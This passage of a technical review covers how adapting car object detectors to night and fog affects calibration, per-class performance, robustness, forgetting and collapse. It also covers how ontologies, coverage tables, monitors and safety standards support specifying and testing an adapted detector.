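On nine adaptation tasks with pictures of everyday objects, the average calibration error after one adversarial adaptation method was 31.3%. A temperature fitted with source labels reduced it to 16.7%, Penso's method to 7.9%, and a temperature fitted with target labels to 5.2%. The result of Penso's method depends on its estimate of the model's accuracy on the target data. With another adaptation method, the calibration error was 10.3% using the estimated accuracy and 5.5% using the true accuracy.

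Both approaches are promising for the running example because they need no labels for night images. However, neither Li and colleagues nor Penso tested object detectors, and even perfect calibration would not reveal pedestrians for whom the detector outputs no box.

### Classes that get worse

mAP averages over classes, so it can rise while performance on the most important class falls. If seven of eight classes gain 3 points each and pedestrians lose 10, mAP still rises by 1.4 points.

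Average precision for pedestrians fell in two of the tests described earlier, one using automatic labels for the self-driving bus and the other using Cui and colleagues' night detector. This measure doesn't show how many more pedestrians the detectors missed at a fixed threshold.

Deshmukh and colleagues note that feature alignment can leave the worst classes under-adapted, because it matches only the overall distributions. Confirmation bias can also affect classes unequally. False alarms may build up in a frequent class, while few objects from low-scoring classes pass the confidence filter.

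A safety test should list how performance on each class changes after adaptation, measured at the operating threshold. For pedestrians, engineers also need enough labelled examples to tell a real decline from chance.

### Corrupted images and deliberate attacks

Adapting a detector to fog doesn't necessarily prepare it for a dirty lens or motion blur. *Towards Corruption-Agnostic Robust Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a domain adaptation method, a training method designed for corrupted images, and a combination of the two. All three still performed worse when the target images had kinds of corruption absent from training.

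Deliberate attacks are a harder test, in which an attacker changes an image slightly, often too little for people to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhang, 2021) found that adapted models had limited robustness to such attacks.

The usual defence, adversarial training, is difficult to combine with adaptation. It finds the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to predict the correct label despite that change. This requires correct labels, which target images lack. Training on a wrong pseudo-label would teach the network to keep giving the wrong answer when the image changes slightly. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) avoids the problem by transferring robustness from networks already adversarially trained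 on other data.

Even adaptation methods designed to withstand attacks are much less accurate on attacked images. On VisDA-2017, the method in *Towards Trustworthy Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) correctly classifies 72.5% of ordinary target images and 53.8% of attacked ones, and it outperformed earlier methods.

These studies cover classification. *Exploring Robustness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) also tries to make adapted networks more resistant to attack, but for segmentation. For detectors, *Adversarial Attacked Teacher for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) finds that low-quality pseudo-labels are particularly vulnerable, and attacks the teacher during training to make its labels more reliable.

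None of this shows whether adapting a detector from clear days to night makes it more or less robust. Engineers could test this by running the original and adapted detectors on labelled images with the same added blur, noise and lens dirt, with each detector's threshold fixed in advance, as in AegisBench. The drop in recall from each disturbance would be more informative than the final scores, because the adapted detector may start from a higher recall.

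### Performance in the old conditions

Some detectors perform much worse in their original conditions after adaptation, as LiDAR Distillation did on its original scanner and the German road-sign network did after retraining on Chinese images.

Smaller changes to a network can cause much smaller losses. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) adapted a safety evaluator, a network that judges from a camera image whether a vehicle is in a safe position. For each new image, their method averages the network's predictions over several altered copies, then takes one training step to make the average more certain. The table shows results for a simulated racing car, where "safe" means on the track. The shifted images come from a model that predicts future camera views and distorts them.

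| Measure | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on normal images | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| F1 on shifted images | 63.9 | 81.7 |
| Unsafe normal images judged safe | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| Unsafe shifted images judged safe | 52.8% | 7.1% |

This is one of the clearest before-and-after results for a dangerous error, and results on normal images worsened only slightly. The gains were weaker in a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the share of unsafe shifted images judged safe fell only from 21.5% to 16.7%. On normal images that share rose from 0.5% to 1.3%, and on a mixture of normal and shifted images it barely changed. The task is also much easier than finding pedestrians in a street, because the network gives one yes-or-no answer per image.

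Larger driving models can lose knowledge too. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) examines what vision-language models forget when developers fine-tune them for driving, especially about rare and safety-critical situations. It proposes putting the driving knowledge into an added module so that training doesn't overwrite the original network.

Continual adaptation makes forgetting harder to notice because the detector keeps changing after its last test. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that forgetting should be a main measure of such methods. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) points out that many of these methods must adapt again whenever earlier conditions return. A detector that worked well in sunshine might therefore perform badly for a while when the sun returns after fog.

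Keeping separate detectors for day, night and fog would prevent the forgetting, but the car would then have to select the right one, which can be difficult. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images, but their estimators could not reliably detect fog. Dusk and thin mist would also fall between the categories.

### Collapse during long adaptation

If a network adapts for long enough, its errors can accumulate until it assigns nearly every image to one of a few classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, call this model collapse. It is an extreme form of the confirmation bias described earlier. A training goal that rewards certainty can favour collapse, because a network that always predicts the same class can be completely certain.

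The simplest protection is to restore the original network at regular intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. This removes useful adaptation along with the errors, so accuracy drops after each reset. A fixed interval can also be too long if conditions change quickly.

Lim and colleagues instead reset when the predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the network's raw scores over a batch of images, convert them into class probabilities p_c, and calculate:

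C = Σ_c p_c · log p_c

With four equally common classes, C is about −1.39. If one class makes up 97% and the others 1% each, C is about −0.17. The program resets part of the network when C rises above its running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, because wrong labels damage those first, and resets more layers when the jump in C is larger. On the hardest version of a benchmark with continually changing image corruptions, the full method improved on the best earlier one by 44%.

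Lim and colleagues tested classifiers, but C could be misleading for a detector on the road. A car that leaves a busy city centre for a motorway will meet almost nothing but other vehicles, so C would rise even if every prediction were correct. A detector can also collapse by treating everything as background, and a check based only on the classes of its reported boxes might miss this.

*VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) reports that noisy pseudo-labels frequently cause detectors for aerial and satellite images to collapse during adaptation to a new domain.

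Some pseudo-label errors are more harmful than others. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) reports that deliberately shifting and resizing 60% of the initial pseudo-label boxes, which guide part of the detector's training, lowered mAP only from 47.4 to 46.9. The detector's most trusted pseudo-labels initially had a precision of 92%, so few of them were wrong. Neither result measures how many real objects had no pseudo-label, which is the error most likely to train a detector to miss pedestrians.

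### Rule violations

It is unclear whether anyone has counted a detector's rule violations before and after adapting it to a new domain. The main adaptation studies use no rules, and the experiments on ROAD-R cover only one city. ROAD++ would make this measurement possible.

A single count of violations could be hard to interpret. If poor light lowers all of a detector's scores, more boxes will lack a label that ROAD-R requires and fewer will have contradictory labels. Adaptation that raises the scores could reverse both changes. Researchers would need to count the two kinds of violation separately and also report missed detections.

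Of these properties, only hard constraints are guaranteed to hold after adaptation, because they don't depend on what the detector has learned. A solver that repairs every output will enforce its rules at night, after retraining and even after a collapse, with no new labels. It can still choose the wrong repair, and will do so more often if the new conditions have made the detector's confidence scores unreliable.

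## How can an ontology help specify, test and monitor an adapted detector?

In the experiments so far, written knowledge changed a detector's training or outputs. Engineers can also leave the detector unchanged and use an ontology to describe the conditions in which the detector must work. From this description, they can identify which conditions are missing from their test data, what a monitor should look for on the road, and which tests to repeat after adaptation.

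### Describing the operating conditions

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A very short ODD would be "city streets, in daylight and dry weather". In the running example, the engineers want to add night and fog.

The six-layer model sorts everything in a road scene into layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) adapts it to cities.

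| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | A lane, a pedestrian crossing |
| 2 | Roadside structures | A school |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | A lane closed for roadworks |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | A cyclist, a parked car |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Fog, heavy rain |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio message from a traffic light |

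Earlier versions had four or five layers and differed in details. For example, one grouped lane markings with the road and another with the traffic signs. Either grouping works if everyone on a project uses the same one.

The layers only sort things, so Westhofen and colleagues added logic in their 2022 ontology. They began with a catalogue of about 300 criticality phenomena, which are factors associated with greater danger in traffic, and formalised 16 of them. One is a pedestrian on the roadway:

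PedestrianOnRoadway ≡ Pedestrian ⊓ ∃intersects.DriveableLane

Pedestrian ≡ Human ⊓ ¬∃drives.Vehicle

Suppose a scene description contains three facts:

1. h is a human who drives no vehicle.
2. l is a driveable lane.
3. The area that h occupies overlaps l.

An ordinary geometry program can calculate the third fact from positions. The reasoner infers from the first fact that h is a pedestrian and, adding the other two, that h is a pedestrian on the roadway. The scene therefore belongs to the class of scenes with this danger.

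The first fact has to include that h drives no vehicle. Under the open-world assumption, a reasoner does not treat a missing fact as false, so without this information it would not classify h as a pedestrian. The assumption stops the reasoner from inferring that a road is empty, but it can also prevent the reasoner from recognising a danger.

Westhofen and colleagues tested their program on drone recordings of four junctions in Aachen. In one recording, a car had to brake for a pedestrian who had been hidden behind parked vehicles. The program detected that the car and the pedestrian were hidden from each other and that their relative speed was high. It did not report strong braking, because the deceleration was just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s².

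In 16 recordings totaling three minutes, it found 114,922 phenomena, or about 628 per scene. Most were hidden lane markings and other infrastructure. There are far too many phenomena to use as warnings, but such results could help engineers search a large collection for certain kinds of scenes.

A drone also has a much better view than a car. Westhofen and colleagues assumed that the scene facts were complete and correct. If a car's detector misses the pedestrian, the reasoner has no fact from which to infer the danger.

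### Finding gaps in the test data

A coverage table has a cell for each combination of conditions in the ODD, and each cell gives the number of test recordings with those conditions. Suppose the engineers in the running example have paid for a labelled test set. The numbers below are invented and include only recordings with at least one pedestrian or cyclist.

| Weather | Pedestrian, day | Pedestrian, night | Cyclist, day | Cyclist, night |
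|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 120 | 31 | 64 | 9 |
| Rain | 38 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Fog | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The set has no cyclists on rainy or foggy nights, but this gap is visible only in the full table. Counting each condition separately would miss it, because the set contains cyclists, night and fog. Counting pairs would also miss it, because the set contains cyclists at night, cyclists in fog and foggy nights.

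Many of the other cells have too few recordings. Patel and Jung calculate that testing even a 20% limit on failures requires at least 17 independent recordings. Only four of the 12 cells have that many.

An ontology helps to fill in this table correctly, although a spreadsheet could store it. A reasoner can find impossible cells, such as sun glare on a foggy night (an example from Westhofen and colleagues). The class hierarchy ensures that each cyclist also counts as a vulnerable road user. A recording without a weather label counts as "unknown", not "clear".

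Real tables quickly become large. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the development of a stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI. The detector must cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. The data must represent "each viable combination" of these levels, out of a total of 4³ × 3³ = 1,728.

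If "dark" means night and all glare comes from the sun, a single axiom removes 432 of the combinations. Multiplying the remaining 1,296 by the dataset's 43 sign classes gives 55,728 cells. The dataset has about 52,000 images, too few to put one in every cell.

Engineers therefore have to decide which cells matter most. In Hawkins's example, the team adds test images of combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The team also finds too few images of heavy rain and fills such gaps with synthetic images. The coverage table should count synthetic images separately, because a detector that works in artificial fog may still fail in real fog.

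An ontology can also specify a synthetic dataset. In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues describe a method for building an ontology of a perception system's surroundings, including features that matter particularly to neural networks. They used the method to create a synthetic test set for a case similar to those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. This shows that the method can produce a test set, but not that results on the set predict how many pedestrians a detector will miss on real roads.

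*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) uses an ontology to describe rare scenarios and proposes generating synthetic training data from them. Using one ontology for both training and test data would be risky, because a condition missing from the ontology would be missing from both.

Even a full table has no cell for a condition nobody has thought of, such as frost on the lens. Westhofen and colleagues propose looking for traffic conflicts that no known factor explains and adding the missing factors to the ontology. They assume that there are finitely many such factors and that each leaves traces in the data, so unexplained conflicts should become rarer over time.

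### Keeping a record of failures

When a detector fails, engineers can store the scene as a set of facts and write a rule that finds similar cases. Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences for Discovery and Formalization*, do this with a system called CAIRO:

1. Several models detect, outline and classify the objects in an image.
2. A program records the objects and their relations, such as "left of" or "hidden by", in a format based on the six-layer model.
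3. A reasoner searches the facts with rules that people have written.
4. A person checks the results and can change the size or colours of an object to investigate the cause.

In one test, a small stop-sign pattern on a large vehicle made the detector Faster R-CNN miss the vehicle completely. CAIRO found the problem with a rule about traffic signs on vehicles:

TrafficSign(t) ∧ PartOf(t, v) ∧ Vehicle(v) ∧ HighOcclusion(v) → Failure(t)

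This rule needs the fact that v is a vehicle. Faster R-CNN had not supplied that fact, so it had to come from another model. The researchers then changed the size of the pattern. Faster R-CNN found the vehicle again when the pattern hid at most 5% of it or between 30% and 60%.

Another test was less convincing. Faster R-CNN recognised a car on a desert road with 97% confidence, but labelled it a person with 99% confidence after an image generator replaced the background. CAIRO reported a missing number plate and oddly sized wheels in both images, so these warnings did not distinguish the correct label from the wrong one. It also reported missing lane markings in the second image, but that was a change in the background.

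Polavaram and colleagues present these as demonstrations and do not measure how many failures CAIRO finds or how often it raises false alarms. CAIRO cannot find an object that all its models miss, or a failure that nobody has written a rule for. It is also slow, as the reasoner took 865 seconds per frame on average and the whole process took about 17 minutes.

These times rule it out for use in a moving car, but engineers could use the stored failures as a regression test. After adapting a detector to fog, they could run it on every recorded scene and check whether old failures had returned.

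### Plausibility checks on the road

Some checks compare an object's label with its surroundings while the system is running. In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, Adilova, Schulz and colleagues tested such checks for pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights. Their rules use an object's colour, what is underneath and behind it, and its distance from other objects. Under one rule, an object is more likely to be a pedestrian if it stands on a pavement near a traffic light.

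The program uses Probabilistic Soft Logic, in which every statement has a score between 0 and 1. Suppose "the object is on a pavement" scores 0.9, "the object is near a second object" scores 0.8, and "the second object is a traffic light" scores 0.9. Under the Łukasiewicz relaxation, the conditions together score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.6. The rule is fully satisfied if "the object is a pedestrian" scores at least 0.6.

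If the network gives "pedestrian" only 0.3, the program has to balance the rule against the network's output. With equal weights, squared penalties and no other rules, it would assign 0.45.

Adilova and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and the program learned their weights from labelled images. The learned weights also exposed bad rules. For example, a rule that objects near a traffic sign are more likely to be pedestrians received a weight close to zero.

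They then added artificial fog, frost, snow and excessive brightness to driving images, at five strengths. The scores of a small segmentation network fell as these effects got stronger, while the scores from the rules hardly changed. Combining the network with the rules gave better scores than the network alone.

These results do not apply directly to a detector, because the object outlines came from human labels and stayed correct however bad the image was. The program only had to assign each outlined object to one of three classes. The test therefore included no missed pedestrians, which the rules could not have found, and no false alarms from empty patches of road. Rules based on typical scenes may also help least in the most dangerous ones. For instance, the pavement rule does not help identify a pedestrian standing in the car's lane.

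Westhofen and colleagues suggest that a monitor test whether a scene agrees with the ontology and whether it is still inside the ODD. A pedestrian moving at 40 km/h might fail the first test, and dense fog might fail the second if the ODD excludes it. They have not tried this in a moving car, and their reasoner already needed a lot of time and memory for the drone recordings. Westhofen later combined ontology queries with temporal logic in *Ontologies as a connecting and formal element for developing automated systems*, but listed efficient algorithms as future work.

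The monitor also needs reliable information about the conditions. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. They rate the possible injuries as severe and require several kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD. A fog monitor that relied only on the camera would risk a similar error, since Taylor and colleagues could not reliably recognise fog from camera images.

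### Sets of labels instead of one label

If a detector can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a cyclist at night, the system can report both labels as a conformal prediction set. Conformal prediction limits how often the set omits the right label, whereas conformal risk control limits the share of missed objects.

Planning software may need a single class instead of a set. The system can then use the class hierarchy to replace the set {pedestrian, bicyclist} with the smallest class that contains both, "vulnerable road user". This parent class is correct whenever the set contains the right label, so if the sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time, the parent classes are correct at least 90% of the time too.

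The parent class is sometimes too general to be useful. For {pedestrian, litter bin}, it might be only "object", which does not indicate whether to expect movement.

Rules can also make the sets smaller. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents COCOCO, a method for systems that predict concepts and derive an action from them. It starts with one set of possible actions and another of possible concept combinations. It then needs only one pass to remove every action that none of the combinations leads to, and every combination that leads to none of the actions.

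Under the earlier rule, a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the action set contains only "stop", and the concept sets rule out a red light but leave open whether there is a pedestrian.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Action under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Stop | Kept |
| No | No | Go | Removed |

The only remaining explanation for stopping is a pedestrian. But if the action set had wrongly contained only "go", the same step would have ruled out the pedestrian.

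The guarantee limits how often this can happen. If each initial set omits the truth at most 5% of the time, both contain it at least 90% of the time. Correct and complete rules never remove the truth from such a pair, so both final sets also contain it at least 90% of the time. With imperfect rules, the guaranteed rate falls in proportion to how often the rules fail.

This guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, holds only on average. After adapting the detector, the engineers have to calibrate again with labelled images from the new conditions.

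Systems with many concepts need a lot of calibration data. For the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, the simplest version of the method divides a 10% error allowance into 21 parts of about 0.48%. Each concept then needs at least 209 labelled examples before its set can exclude anything. Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a version that does not divide the allowance.

Like rules about single boxes, none of these methods helps with a pedestrian who has no box.

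### What safety standards ask for after a change

A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even though its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448 addresses hazards of this kind. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include inadequate performance (ISO, 2022). The 2022 edition added a clause on what to observe after a function reaches its users and how to evaluate and resolve safety issues.

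*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI in vehicles, including its training data and tests. ISO has already marked it for revision.

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles from 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it concerns the quality of a company's safety case, the argument that its vehicles are safe, and is not a test. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, UL 4600 does not require any particular technology, so a company can choose whether to use an ontology.

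Retraining a detector affects how it is specified, tested and monitored. *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5* argues that complying with ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 (which covers faults in electronics and software) requires a change impact analysis before an updated model goes into a vehicle. Hawkins lists the main requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, several of which matter when a model or its ODD changes.

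| Demand | Standard | How an ontology can help | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the effects of a change before deployment | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Link each safety claim to its conditions and data | Proof that a claim still holds |
| Define the inputs in enough detail | ISO/PAS 8800 | Define new conditions, such as levels of fog | Evidence of which conditions affect the detector |
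| Update datasets when requirements change or failures occur in use | ISO/PAS 8800 | Find empty cells and similar past failures | New recordings and labels |
| Test the safety requirements throughout the defined inputs | ISO/PAS 8800 | Organise the test cases by condition | Measured miss rates |
| Report conditions in which the requirements are not met | ISO/PAS 8800 | Define these conditions for a monitor | Reliable recognition of fog |
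| Observe the function in use and resolve safety issues | ISO 21448 | Describe and sort incidents | Notice of objects that nobody knows the car missed |
| Give a credible explanation of why the vehicle is safe | UL 4600 | Keep terms consistent throughout | The evidence itself |

Engineers must also choose measures that match the safety requirements. In Hawkins's example, the detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. The team turns this and two other requirements into one limit, an mAP of at least 0.90, and must justify that meeting this limit satisfies all three. The chosen model met the limit up to a haze strength of 0.5. After adaptation, a detector could still have an mAP of 0.90 but find fewer signs at its operating threshold, so the team should test the 95% requirement directly.

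An ontology can divide driving into classes of scenarios, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable in each. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several principles that ISO 21448 allows engineers to use to decide this, such as requiring a function to be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Engineers then turn the chosen principle into measurable targets for each class.

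Not every change requires repeating all the tests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes linking every safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. An updated component may need only local checks if it still meets the assumptions that the rest of the system relies on. A shift in the data can invalidate the calibration behind a threshold even if the system remains safe.

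In the running example, suppose the planning software relies on the detector missing at most 5% of nearby pedestrians. If the engineers retrain the detector without changing its classes, they have to measure its miss rate and set its threshold again, but they may not have to retest the planner. If they merge pedestrians and cyclists into a single class, the planner can no longer predict the two groups' speeds separately, so the engineers also have to retest the planner.

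Engineers need links from datasets to operating conditions and back to find everything that a change affects. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a formal method for making these links. If the company adds fog to the ODD, engineers could use them to find which datasets contain no fog. They could also find which conditions have lost their evidence when the company discards a faulty set of recordings.

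Companies are still working out how to do this. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, found no established method for modelling ODDs in a form suitable for safety engineering, and no guidance on how detailed they should be. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers for *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800 well, but their organisations mostly had no formal process for following it. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also warn that when a model fails a safety check late in development, collecting new data, retraining and testing again takes far more time and resources than rewriting ordinary code. Developers can therefore save a lot of time and resources by finding an empty cell in a coverage table before they adapt the detector rather than after.
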